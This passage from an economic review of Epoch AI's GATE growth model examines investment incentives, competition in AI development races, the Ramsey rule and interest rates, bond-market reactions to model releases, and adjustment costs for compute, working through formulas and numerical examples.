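The lack of prices makes GATE harder to test. A forecast of explosive growth would normally have implications for interest rates and share prices today, because investors who believed it would already be buying and selling on that basis. The technical paper lists the lack of prices as a limitation for this reason and suggests adding markets as a next step. GATE's predictions about investment and growth can be compared with data, but mostly after the fact.

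GATE also leaves out who receives the income. As AI takes over work, income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of compute and other capital. This shift doesn't affect saving in GATE, because everyone belongs to the same household. Benzell thinks it could matter more than anything in the welfare formula. Investment could speed up if the owners save most of their income, or slow down if they spend it.

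### When a planner can stand in for a market

Economists often solve a planner's problem because it is easier than modeling a market and can give the same answer. The answers match if markets are competitive, people can trade and insure against everything that matters to them, and nobody's decisions have side effects on others. Investors seeking the best return then help bring about the plan the planner would have chosen.

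The economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI considers the planner "a totally reasonable place to start". If markets were sufficiently complete, the reviewer explains, GATE's plan would match the market outcome except for the side effects of research. Even these might disappear if companies could sell all the ideas they produce. The reviewer also thinks that relying on a planner somewhat limits the study of policy, and recommends a fairly easy change: adding taxes and subsidies that push investment away from the planner's choice.

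Benzell doubts that one household's preferences can determine the world's saving, because countries disagree about where and how much to invest, and people save differently at different ages. Governments can also change the world's saving by running deficits or launching a large AI program. He would rather let users enter a fixed saving rate and see what happens when they change it. Fradkin objects less strongly, and both note that economists have learned a lot from other growth models with a single household.

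A fixed saving rate would make the assumption easier to see and keep the model from jumping to 24% of GWP in the first year. But, as with rules of thumb, saving would no longer respond when AI became more profitable. The planner may respond far too strongly, but it is also hard to believe that saving wouldn't respond at all to a technology that could change returns this much.

The planner also trains one model for the whole world, while competing companies each train their own. Benzell suggests dividing the training compute by five because the leading laboratories repeat one another's work. In GATE, a fivefold cut in the largest run would leave AI able to do about 12% fewer of the tasks that remain to be automated. Benzell thinks the cut might delay progress by only a year, because compute grows so quickly. Fradkin guesses that competing companies would spend too little in total, because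 they can't capture the full value of their research, though a race might instead lead them to spend too much.

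## Private returns, social returns and competition

GATE's planner buys chips until the last dollar brings society $1 of benefits in today's money. A firm that can charge for only half of the benefits would stop much sooner, when the last dollar still brings society $2. But a firm whose revenue comes partly from customers it takes from rivals may keep buying even when the last dollar brings society less than $1. So firms could invest less or more than GATE's planner does, even if GATE models the technology correctly.

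### Benefits that firms cannot charge for

Rivals can copy much of what an AI laboratory learns. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats a model's abilities as a kind of capital that any number of people can use at once and that its owner can only partly keep others from using. The Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip observes that open-source models, which anyone can download, consistently catch up with the best models within months. A laboratory that pays to be first may therefore have only months to earn back the extra cost.

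Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that AI laboratories can't stop spending and collect their profits, because others would catch up. It uses the example of EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s but needed a rescue by 1980. Copying can therefore lower spending by discouraging companies from entering the field, but it can also raise spending by forcing those already there to keep paying for new models.

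Price competition passes some of the gains to users. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Use would have to be about five times as high to keep revenue the same. Part of the fall probably comes from better chips and algorithms, so the total fall overstates what competition costs developers.

Low prices discourage spending on training more than spending on chips. In a competitive market, the rent on a chip equals the value of the last chip's work. Someone who adds one more chip therefore receives about what it is worth to society, even though users get more value from the other chips than they pay for. But training is a fixed cost, so if competition pushes the price of using a model down to the cost of running it, no revenue is left to pay for the training.

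A tax is also a loss to the firm that pays it, although for society as a whole it mostly moves money from one party to another. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and its owner could charge $12 billion for its services. If the owner sees a 20% chance that a government will take all of this revenue, it expects only $9.6 billion and won't build. Potlogea and Ho mention punitive taxes on unusually high AI profits, and rules that slow adoption, among the possible reasons actual spending is so far below GATE's figure.

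Firms may also question whether enough people will buy what AI produces. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that automation could shrink the consumer market that makes AI innovation profitable. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization of central banks, presents simulations from this line of work. The simulations include workers and capital owners, who spend different shares of any extra income. As automation moves income away from workers, firms foresee weaker demand and stop automating. Growth first rises and then falls below its historical rate of 2% a year.

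This happens only in some versions of the model, depending on how much AI profits rely on consumer spending. In others, growth becomes explosive. GATE can't produce such a bottleneck, because one household receives all the income and the planner doesn't have to sell anything.

### What GATE's R&D wedge changes

GATE has an optional setting, the "R&D wedge", for the difference between private and social returns to research. The wedge, written ξ, divides research spending in the planner's calculations. For software research, the planner then expects

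growth in software efficiency = k × (research spending / ξ)^0.14

where k gets smaller as software improves and further progress becomes harder. Hardware research has a similar formula. Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10 and found that AI investment in 2025 barely changed.

One reason is that a wedge of 10 has a smaller effect than its size suggests. The planner treats $5 billion of software research as if it were $500 million, but returns diminish so quickly that the growth it expects falls only from 70% a year to about 51%. If nothing else changed, the planner would cut the software budget by roughly 30%. The formula in *GATE* for the return on an extra research dollar omits a division by ξ. As printed, it implies that a wedge of 10 raises that return about sevenfold. The omission is almost certainly a mistake, because the accompanying text describes the opposite effect.

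The more important reason is that the wedge lowers the perceived returns to research but not to chips, where most of the budget probably goes. Slower software progress might even lead the planner to buy more chips, since it would need more of them to reach the same effective compute.

Leaving chips out is reasonable for inference, where a competitive market pays owners roughly what an extra chip is worth. It is harder to defend for training, because rivals can imitate a trained model much as they can a research result. Training also uses about 90% of compute at the start of the simulation, so a wedge on training compute could reduce the planner's early investment much more than a wedge on research budgets does.

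Even when the planner is also unsure how much work AI can automate, it invests about 15% of GWP, or $15.6 trillion. That is still more than 40 times what the five largest builders of data centers invested in 2025.

### When a race costs more than its prize is worth

Suppose five laboratories compete for a market that will bring the winner $100 billion in profit. Half of this is profit that the makers of older products will lose, and users gain nothing beyond what they pay for. The prize is then worth $50 billion to society. Each laboratory's chance depends on how much it spends compared with the others:

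chance of winning = own spending / total spending

If the other four spend $16 billion each, the fifth also does best by spending $16 billion. Its one-in-five chance of winning is worth $20 billion, so it expects a profit of $4 billion. If it spent only $8 billion, its chance would fall to one in nine, worth about $11 billion, and its expected profit would fall to about $3 billion. All five therefore spend $16 billion each, for a total of $80 billion. This is $30 billion more than the prize is worth to society, even though every laboratory expects a profit. With only two laboratories, each would spend $25 billion, and the total would equal the prize's value to society.

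The economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed competition in research in 1980. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) place this work among the early models of innovation races and describe it as relating market structure to the speed of research through a single investment choice. A firm in such a race values winning at the full private prize. It has no reason to consider how its extra spending lowers its rivals' chances, so it can end up investing much as if the whole market were there for it to win.

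Stanford Economic Review (2026) applies a related argument to AI, based on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's model of growth through the replacement of old products. A firm that replaces a rival's product ignores the profit it destroys, so firms may innovate too fast. In Aghion and Howitt's model, though, each innovation also helps later innovators, and innovation can be too slow when this benefit outweighs the destroyed profits.

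The conclusion of the five-laboratory example is also easy to reverse. If users gained a further $60 billion in benefits that the winner couldn't charge for, the prize would be worth $110 billion to society, more than the laboratories spend. Extra spending might also bring the technology sooner, but in the example it affects only who wins. The economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI suggests a market where the winner takes nearly everything could act like a subsidy for research. GATE's wedge, as Epoch AI describes it, only lowers the returns to research.

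### Models of competing AI developers

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, estimates this effect with a model in which firms compete for a few dominant positions and each invests more than the social returns justify. Using data from company accounts and disclosed deals, it finds that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. The ratio rises to about three if demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall. In that case, more of the revenue from new capacity probably comes from rivals' customers and less from new uses. Both ratios depend on the assumption that a few firms win most of the market, and would be smaller if many developers could share it.

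*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories, each of which devotes a constant share of its existing compute to research on more capable AI. Faster research improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the value of all three. When the laboratories race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months.

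Gan takes the 18 months as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories put half of their compute into research. The model shows how strong the contest must be for them to go that fast. Without the prize, a laboratory would accept another month of delay to reduce cumulative hazard, the model's measure of total risk, by 0.0075. At racing speed, a month of delay would reduce it by 0.083, but the laboratories still refuse to wait.

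Compute in Gan's model doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so the model can't show whether they buy too many chips. It does suggest that competition moves compute from customers to research. The joint payoff also leaves out customers' gains and the losses of everyone outside the laboratories, so the 69 months are not an estimate of what would be best for society.

Gan finds that copying could end the race. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, so copying is more likely to weaken the race than to stop it.

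Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical market size above which firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value. They also find that giving each firm more resources always makes its expected arrival earlier.

In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms choose how many tasks to automate, and automation reduces demand for all their products. Each of N equal firms bears only 1/N of the lost demand, so together they automate more than they would if they cooperated. With many firms and the paper's illustrative settings, they automate twice as much. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, demand falls in a similar way, but firms foresee the smaller market and stop investing. The two results are compatible because competing firms can automate too much at first and later find that too few customers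 remain to pay for the next innovation.

### How market power changes the incentive to build

A dominant firm may build early to keep others out. Suppose it earns $100 billion a year alone, but if a second firm entered, each would earn $40 billion. The dominant firm would pay up to $60 billion a year to prevent entry, while the entrant would pay at most $40 billion a year to get in. If there is only one good site for a large data center, the dominant firm can outbid the entrant, even if it has little use for the extra capacity. *The AI investment race* cites Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's classic 1982 analysis of this motive. A firm with rivals also loses more by waiting for better information.

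If no competitor is about to enter, the same firm may choose not to build. Suppose a new data center costs $2 billion and would bring in $3 billion, but would also lower prices enough to cost the firm $1.5 billion on its existing sales. The firm would lose $0.5 billion by building. A newcomer with no existing sales would make $1 billion, and society would gain too, because customers would save the $1.5 billion that the existing firm loses.

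Competition can also weaken the incentive to expand. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two developers that first choose how capable to make their AI and then set prices. Competition reduces what they earn from additional capability, while a dominant developer has a stronger incentive to expand its compute. In Gan's model, by contrast, each laboratory has more reason to race when there are more laboratories. The results probably differ because developers in *Power Couple?* share a market and compete on price, while those in Gan's model gain by arriving first.

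### Too much or too little investment

It is not known whether private investors build too much or too little AI capacity overall. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds both outcomes in versions of one model. In one version, investors ignore how their AI capacity adds to a risk that everyone shares, and a small coordinated cut in capacity would make people better off. In another version, which also lets the relative prices of goods change, a planner can improve welfare by adding capacity. Epoch AI's reviewer likewise doubts that private firms do too little AI research, because firms ignore harms such as loss of control over weapons as well as benefits such as shared knowledge.

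From society's standpoint, companies could spend too little on research that others can easily copy and too much on training runs that repeat one another's work. A race between companies also makes total spending harder to interpret, because a company that fears losing its market may invest heavily even if it doesn't expect AI to be very productive.

Over-investment in a race would push spending up, so it can't explain why actual spending is so far below GATE's figure. If the $381 billion that the five largest builders invested in 2025 was 1.5 times the efficient level, in line with the BIS estimate, the efficient level was about $254 billion, roughly a hundredth of what GATE's planner spends. Most of the difference between the two models must therefore come from their assumptions about what AI is worth and how soon it will pay off.

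## Consumption smoothing and real interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, because most people would rather live moderately well for two years than poorly in the first and lavishly in the second. Economists call this preference consumption smoothing. If everyone foresaw an AI boom, savers would demand higher returns just as AI companies wanted to raise more money, so the real interest rate (the return on a safe loan after inflation) would rise.

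### The Ramsey rule

A formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey gives the size of this effect. GATE's planner values an extra dollar of consumption next year at e^(−β) × (c(1) / c(0))^(−η) dollars today. A dollar invested for a year at a real return r grows to e^r dollars, and under the best plan these are worth exactly the dollar given up:

e^r × e^(−β) × (c(1) / c(0))^(−η) = 1

Taking logarithms gives the Ramsey rule:

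r = β + η × growth rate of consumption per person

The required return is the discount rate, β, plus η times the growth rate of consumption, which compensates people for postponing consumption until they are richer. With GATE's values of 5% for β and 1.45 for η, consumption growth of 2% a year requires a return of about 8%, and growth of 20% requires 34%.

| Consumption growth per year | Required return, η = 1 | Required return, η = 1.45 | Required return, η = 3 |
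|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 7% | 7.9% | 11% |
| 10% | 15% | 19.5% | 35% |
| 20% | 25% | 34% | 65% |

Fast consumption growth makes distant benefits nearly worthless to the planner. With the default settings, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 45 cents today if consumption grows by 2% a year, but about 3 cents if it grows by 20%.

The value of η has reasonable support. *GATE* cites a review of 2,735 estimates of how readily people move consumption between years. The average estimate for the United States implies an η of about 1.7, and Epoch AI chose a lower value because people in richer countries seem more willing to delay consumption.

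The 5% discount rate is harder to defend. It is based partly on the 3% to 7% rates that developed countries use to discount future consumption. Those rates normally include an allowance for growth already, so GATE probably counts growth twice. If 5% were the total required return at 2% growth, β would be about 2%, and the planner would invest even more.

### Why the planner invests so much anyway

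Consumption smoothing should discourage the planner from suddenly increasing investment. If the $25 trillion came entirely out of consumption, households would consume about a third less in 2025. To return to their old level two years later, their consumption would have to grow by about 20% a year. The planner would therefore require a return of 34% even if households ended up no richer than at the start.

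AI investment in the default simulation can earn that much because it pays off so soon. Suppose $25 trillion of spending adds $25 trillion a year to output, starting two years later. Discounted at 34% a year, the first three years of extra output are worth about $28 trillion today, which is more than the investment cost. If the extra output started after five years instead, it would be worth only about $16 trillion, even if it continued forever. This calculation is generous because chips wear out and later investment produces some of the gain.

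The planner can also avoid much of the cut in consumption by taking money from ordinary investment. The world saves about 27% of its output, or $30 trillion a year, and nearly all of that goes to replacing worn-out ordinary capital. GATE starts with $450 trillion of this capital, which loses 6.5% of its value each year. If the planner moved $25 trillion from ordinary investment to AI for one year, the stock of factories, roads and buildings would shrink by about 5%. This would lower output by just under 2%, or roughly $2 trillion a year.

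GATE's planner has a reason to cut ordinary investment even without AI. With the default settings, the last dollar of ordinary capital adds 8.6 cents a year to output and loses 6.5 cents to wear, for a net return of about 2%. The planner requires at least 5%, even if consumption isn't growing. Some of the $25 trillion may therefore come from ordinary investment that the planner had reason to cut anyway. The planner would have to rebuild ordinary capital later for the digital workforce to use.

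One kind of investment crowds out another when the two compete for the same saving. This may already be happening to a mild degree in the United States. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that spending on data centers pushes interest rates up, but that lower investment in housing offsets this for now. Horwich also finds that greater wealth has led people to consume more, which adds to the upward pressure on rates. GATE's planner, by contrast, might reduce consumption.

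### Borrowing from abroad

A single country has another source of money:

investment = domestic saving + net borrowing from abroad

If American companies want to build more data centers than Americans are willing to finance, foreigners can lend the rest. Americans don't have to consume less, and may even consume more because they expect to be richer. In a small open economy, the world interest rate sets the required return, however fast the country itself grows. The world is a closed economy with nobody else to borrow from, so the required return must rise until people save enough to fund the investment.

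Wachter and Wachter assume an open economy, in which global investors supply any amount of money to the AI sector at a real return of 15% and to the rest of the economy at 5%. This assumption is reasonable for the $381 billion that the five largest builders invested in 2025, which was just over 1% of world saving. But the $25 trillion investment in GATE would take more than four-fifths of world saving, and no group of lenders could supply that much at the same rate.

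Borrowing abroad also raises interest rates in countries that gain little from AI. Silicon Continent warns that AI growth elsewhere could raise interest rates worldwide, and that if Europe were slow to adopt AI, it would then pay more interest on its public debt without faster growth to help cover it.

### Separating smoothing from risk aversion

GATE's η governs both consumption smoothing and how much people dislike uncertain consumption. With η at 1.45, the household would accept an even chance of doubling its consumption or losing up to 41% of it. With η at 3, it would risk losing only up to 24%. Raising η to 3 to model a more cautious household would also raise the required return at 20% growth from 34% to 65%, even if the future were certain.

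The two attitudes need not go together. A person may be happy to wait ten years for a larger sum and still refuse to gamble with it. The economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin introduced preferences that separate them in 1989. In the simplest version,

welfare today = (consumption today)^(1−b) × (certainty equivalent of future welfare)^b

where b is the weight on the future. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed level of welfare that a person would consider as good as the uncertain future. Risk aversion affects only this certainty equivalent, while a separate parameter, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, determines how easily people trade consumption today for consumption later. The formula above sets it to 1, which corresponds to an η of 1 in the Ramsey rule.

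Wachter and Wachter use this version to drop the assumption of fixed required returns and calculate how AI would affect interest rates. Their discount rate is 2% and ordinary consumption growth is 2.5%, so the Ramsey rule alone would give a safe rate of 4.5%. People also face a 3.6% chance each year of a disaster that reduces consumption by about 14%. This risk makes safe assets more attractive, which lowers the safe rate to 3.63% when risk aversion is 3.

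AI adds a 4% chance each year of a productivity boom. The boom's effect on consumption depends on AI's share of the economy. Wachter and Wachter either hold this share at its level around 2030 in one of three scenarios or set it to 100%. The equity premium is the extra return that investors expect from stocks, which here are a claim on all the economy's consumption.

| AI's share of output | Rise in consumption in a boom | Safe rate | Equity premium |
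|---|---|---|---|
| No AI booms | None | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| 8% | 5% | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| 19% | 13% | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| 39% | 29% | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| 100% | 93% | 4.16% | 3.53% |

When AI makes up the whole economy, booms add about 3.7 percentage points a year to average growth, but the safe rate rises by only about half a point. It would rise by the full 3.7 points if that growth were certain. The rise is smaller because cautious people give most weight to the possibility that no boom comes, in which case they will be glad to have saved. The safe rate in this case is slightly lower than when AI is 39% of the economy, even though the booms are more than three times as large.

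The rise in the safe interest rate depends heavily on risk aversion. With AI at 100% of output, the rate rises by almost two percentage points if risk aversion is 1, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point if it is 6.

Data centers are risky, though, so the total return on shares matters more for investment than the safe rate does. This return, the sum of the table's last two columns, rises from about 4.0% to 7.7%, the full 3.7 points. Higher risk aversion shifts more of the increase from the safe rate to the equity premium without changing the total. Consumption smoothing can therefore make AI investment more expensive even when government bond yields barely move.

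Wachter and Wachter say their calculations understate the effect, because in reality consumption would keep catching up for some time after a boom. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* points out that the model covers AI's upside but not its downside.

### What low interest rates imply about AI

If expected growth raises interest rates, low rates might be evidence that investors don't expect much growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop this argument for two extreme outcomes, one in which AI raises world economic growth above 30% a year and one in which it causes human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so real interest rates should rise in both cases. With a discount rate of 1% and an η of 1, growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%.

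In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

The argument holds only if people value extra money less as they get richer, bond prices reflect what investors believe about the distant future, and nothing else offsets the effect. To support it, Chow and colleagues compare growth with the yields on inflation-linked government bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real yields tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This evidence helps, but these economies never grew at close to 30% a year, and many of the periods overlap.

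Real yields are still far from such levels. Wachter and Wachter put the yield on 30-year Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, at 2.7% in May 2026. Under Chow and colleagues' settings, that yield implies expected consumption growth of 1.7% a year. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) compares current rates with those of the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s and finds them lower than a similar boom would justify.

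The same yield is hard to reconcile with GATE. Its household discounts the future so heavily that it would buy a bond paying 2.7% only if it expected its consumption to fall by 1.6% a year. Lowering GATE's discount rate to fit the bond market would make the planner invest more, which would widen the gap between its investment and actual spending. Companies also borrow at rates far below 34%, so consumption smoothing can't explain why they invest so much less than the planner.

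However, a low yield doesn't rule out a substantial chance of transformative AI. Suppose investors think there is a 50% chance that, 30 years from now, they will be dead or so rich that a bond's payment is worth nothing to them. They would pay half as much for the bond, but this would raise its annual yield by only 2.3 percentage points, because the loss is spread over 30 years. A 10% chance would add less than 0.4 points. A yield of 2.7% is therefore strong evidence against near-certainty of explosive growth within a few years, but much weaker evidence against a 10% chance of it by the 2050s.

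Uncertainty about growth weakens the inference further. Chow and colleagues give a version of the Ramsey rule for uncertain growth, which for an η of 1 is

r = discount rate + expected growth − ½ × variance of growth

If expected growth rises by 2 percentage points and its variance rises by 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20 percentage points), the interest rate doesn't change.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the kind of growth matters too. If AI mostly makes existing goods cheaper, people may soon have as much as they want. If it brings new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich people become, and they would keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept this exception. They also accept that rates might not rise if people care only about how their consumption compares with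 everyone else's, since growth that lifts everyone equally would not make them feel richer.

Prices can reflect the prospect of AI even if ordinary households don't think about it when they save, as long as traders in financial markets foresee it. But a trader who bets against 30-year bonds may have to wait years to be proved right, so it is less certain that the market would correct a mistake.

### Bond yields around AI releases

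A more direct test is how yields move when investors learn something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term Treasury yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. TIPS yields also fell.

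Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases into good and bad news about AI progress, using forecasts on the website Metaculus of when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases, which counted as good news, and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 good-news releases, which is the opposite of what the simple Ramsey argument predicts.

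To check whether this result was due to chance, they repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. For good news and a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, the p-value was 0.007 after correction for testing many bonds at once. This means a pattern at least as strong would appear in fewer than 1% of cases if releases had no effect. A second test, which shifts the bond data in time instead of choosing random dates, gave weaker results, with p-values of 0.03 for the 15-day window and 0.12 for a 30-day window. The direction of the effect held in many checks, but its size is quite uncertain because there were so few releases.

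If the Ramsey logic is right, yields fell because investors became more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, the first explanation implies that the average release reduced expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. All 30 together would have reduced it by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. The second explanation implies that each release lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

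Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations that are consistent with investors expecting faster growth, in which interest rates depend on who gets the income. AI may enrich shareholders while threatening the incomes of people who hold safe bonds, who would then want to save more. Or the gains may go mainly to wealthy people who save much of any extra income, possibly putting some of it in government bonds.

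Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations. Their explanation, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Wachter and Wachter calculate that 2 extra percentage points of annual growth for 30 years could reduce American public debt from about 120% of GDP to 65%. They estimate that the lower default risk could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in the safe rate. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American government default around the releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

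None of these accounts explains why yields didn't rise after bad news. The bad news may not have been very bad, since even around the 13 disappointing releases, forecasters on average slightly raised their estimates of the probability of human-level AI before 2040.

The effect on yields may also depend on the type of model released. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that long-term yields fall after releases of closed models but rise after releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. These effects may partly cancel, so a small overall change in yields could hide larger reactions to each type of release.

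Many estimates of the natural real interest rate, the rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, test whether AI news explains this longer-term rise. Four estimates based on bond prices instead fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points across the three-day windows around AI news. They follow Andrews and Farboodi in using model releases as their AI news, so the two studies are not fully independent. News about government deficits accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and most of the rise remains unexplained.

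Federal Reserve policymakers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Fed governor, who expects AI to raise the natural rate because companies will invest more and households will save less. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, argue that AI will expand production and lower costs, which would allow lower interest rates for some time. Barr's argument is closer to the Ramsey rule, but the bond market's reaction to new AI models so far fits it poorly.

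## Adjustment costs and construction lead times

More chips require more factories and electricity, which take time to add however much a planner or company is willing to pay. Economists model this difficulty in several ways, which have quite different effects on a surge in investment.

An adjustment cost of the kind Fumio Hayashi analyzed in 1982 depends on how fast a firm expands relative to what it already has. The usual version is quadratic:

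total cost = I + (a / 2) × I² / K

Here, I is the new capital at its normal price, K is the existing stock, and a determines how steeply the cost rises. Suppose a is 1 and a firm has machines worth $100 million. Adding $10 million of machines costs an extra $0.5 million, while adding $50 million costs an extra $12.5 million. Because buying five times as many machines raises the extra cost 25-fold, the firm spreads a large expansion over several years. It still expands fastest right after good news, when it is furthest from the size it wants to reach.

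Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Charles Evans attached the cost to something else in a 2005 model of monetary policy. Their firms lose money when they change their rate of investment:

new capital = I × (1 − S(I / last period's I))

The adjustment cost function S is zero when investment equals last period's level and rises as investment moves away from it. A firm that always invests $50 million a year has no adjustment cost, but one that jumps from $10 million to $50 million does. This form was chosen because investment in real economies climbs gradually after an interest rate cut, whereas under Hayashi's cost it would jump at once.

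Time to build, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott introduced in 1982, is purely a delay. A project in their model takes four quarters to complete, and spending more doesn't shorten that time. Its budget is spent evenly over the four quarters, and it produces nothing until it is finished.

An investor who suddenly had $1 trillion for data centers would get them right away under Hayashi's adjustment cost, but fewer than the money would usually buy. Under Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans's adjustment cost, the investor would raise spending over several years. With time to build, the investor would get the usual number of data centers for the money, but no computing power until construction ended.

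### How GATE prices fast expansion

GATE uses Hayashi's kind of cost for both compute and ordinary capital, but makes it much steeper for compute. The formula in *GATE* can be rearranged as

cost / value of existing stock = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a)

where x is the year's additions as a share of the stock. The exponent χ is 4 by default and the timescale a is 2 years. The value of the stock is what it would cost at the frictionless price, the price per chip when nobody is in a hurry. To add 50% to the stock, the planner pays (2^4 − 1) / 8, or 1.875 times the stock's value, for chips that would normally cost 0.5 times its value. It therefore pays 3.75 times the frictionless price.

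Ordinary capital has the quadratic cost with a timescale of one year. The table gives prices as multiples of the frictionless price.

| Added in one year, as a share of the stock | Compute, average price | Compute, cost of the last unit | Ordinary capital, average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 | 1.5 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 | 2 |

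At high spending, the cost of adding compute rises roughly with the fourth power of the amount added, so spending 16 times as much buys only about twice the chips. For example, a planner already adding 200% a year could add about 450% with 16 times the money. At even higher spending, the same 16-fold increase comes closer to exactly doubling the amount added.

With adjustment costs, the planner's $25 trillion buys much less compute than it would at the frictionless price. GATE starts with about 10^28 operations a year of compute, and a dollar of hardware provides 10^18 operations a year, so the starting stock is worth only $10 billion at the frictionless price. By the formula, the starting budget of $200 billion a year for chips and data centers adds about 128% to the stock. If the planner raises that budget 100-fold, to $20 trillion, it adds about 512%, which is only four times as much.

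The starting stock is probably too low, because Epoch AI divided an estimate of the world's computing hardware by ten to allow for hardware that AI developers can't use. But even with a stock ten times as large, spending 100 times as much buys only about five times as many chips. Most of the $25 trillion therefore covers the extra cost of expanding quickly. GATE's adjustment costs slow the growth of compute far more than the growth of spending.

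The paper's illustration of these costs is misleading. In its example, the cost is quadratic with a one-year timescale, and a planner spends as much in a year as the whole capital stock is worth. The paper states that about 70% of this money is lost, but the formula gives a loss of 27%, so 70% is probably the share that becomes new capital. With the default settings for compute, the loss is 63%.

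### Where the settings come from

The exponent of 4 is a judgment. AI chips depend on specialized lithography machines and chemicals, and on advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Epoch AI argues that these are hard to expand quickly, so adjustment costs should rise more steeply than the quadratic costs it uses for ordinary capital. That is a good reason to choose an exponent above 2, but it doesn't help much in choosing one within the range of 3 to 5 that GATE allows.

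A study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 found that they took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. Epoch AI rounds this to 2 years.

GATE represents construction delays as a higher price for rapid investment, but a two-year construction period doesn't imply that doubling the stock in one year costs ten times the normal price. A buyer who needs the chips within a year may be unable to get them at any price, while one who ordered them two years ago may pay hardly any extra.

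The cost of doubling the stock is also very sensitive to the exponent and timescale. It is 2.3 times the frictionless price with an exponent of 3 and a timescale of one year, but 156 times that price with an exponent of 5 and a timescale of four years. Both combinations are within GATE's allowed ranges.

The default cost seems too steep, given how fast computing power is actually growing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) projects that the installed computing power of leading AI chips will keep growing 2.3-fold each year. If 30% of the stock also wears out each year, buyers have to add 160% of the existing stock annually. Under GATE's formula, this costs about 24 times the frictionless price, or 16 times if nothing wears out. GATE bases its frictionless price on Nvidia's H100 chip, at $30,000 to $40,000, and AI companies haven't been paying close to 24 times that.

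Part of the problem is that the formula gives the same cost whether suppliers have spent years preparing for more orders or are taken by surprise. The formula also applies to all purchases, including replacements. Just keeping the stock constant costs 2.3 times the frictionless price, even though the factories that made the old chips could presumably make the new ones.

If the adjustment cost were lower, GATE's planner would get far more compute for the same spending, and the economy might grow even faster. A lower cost would therefore not necessarily make the model's predictions more realistic.

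### Why investment has accelerated

Wachter and Wachter considered quadratic adjustment costs for their model but rejected them. They explain that after a single piece of good news, such costs make investment follow a decelerating path, however quickly firms adjust. Capital spending by the five largest builders of data centers has instead accelerated, growing by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and company forecasts imply growth of 98% in 2026.

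They use a simpler rule, called partial adjustment, in which firms close one-third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year:

capital next year = capital this year + (desired capital − capital this year) / 3

Firms close a third of the remaining gap each year. If the gap is $900 billion, they add $300 billion in the first year, $200 billion in the second and $133 billion in the third. Because the additions also shrink after a single shock under this rule, it doesn't solve the problem the paper raises. The paper avoids the conflict by applying the rule only from 2029 and using actual and projected spending until 2027.

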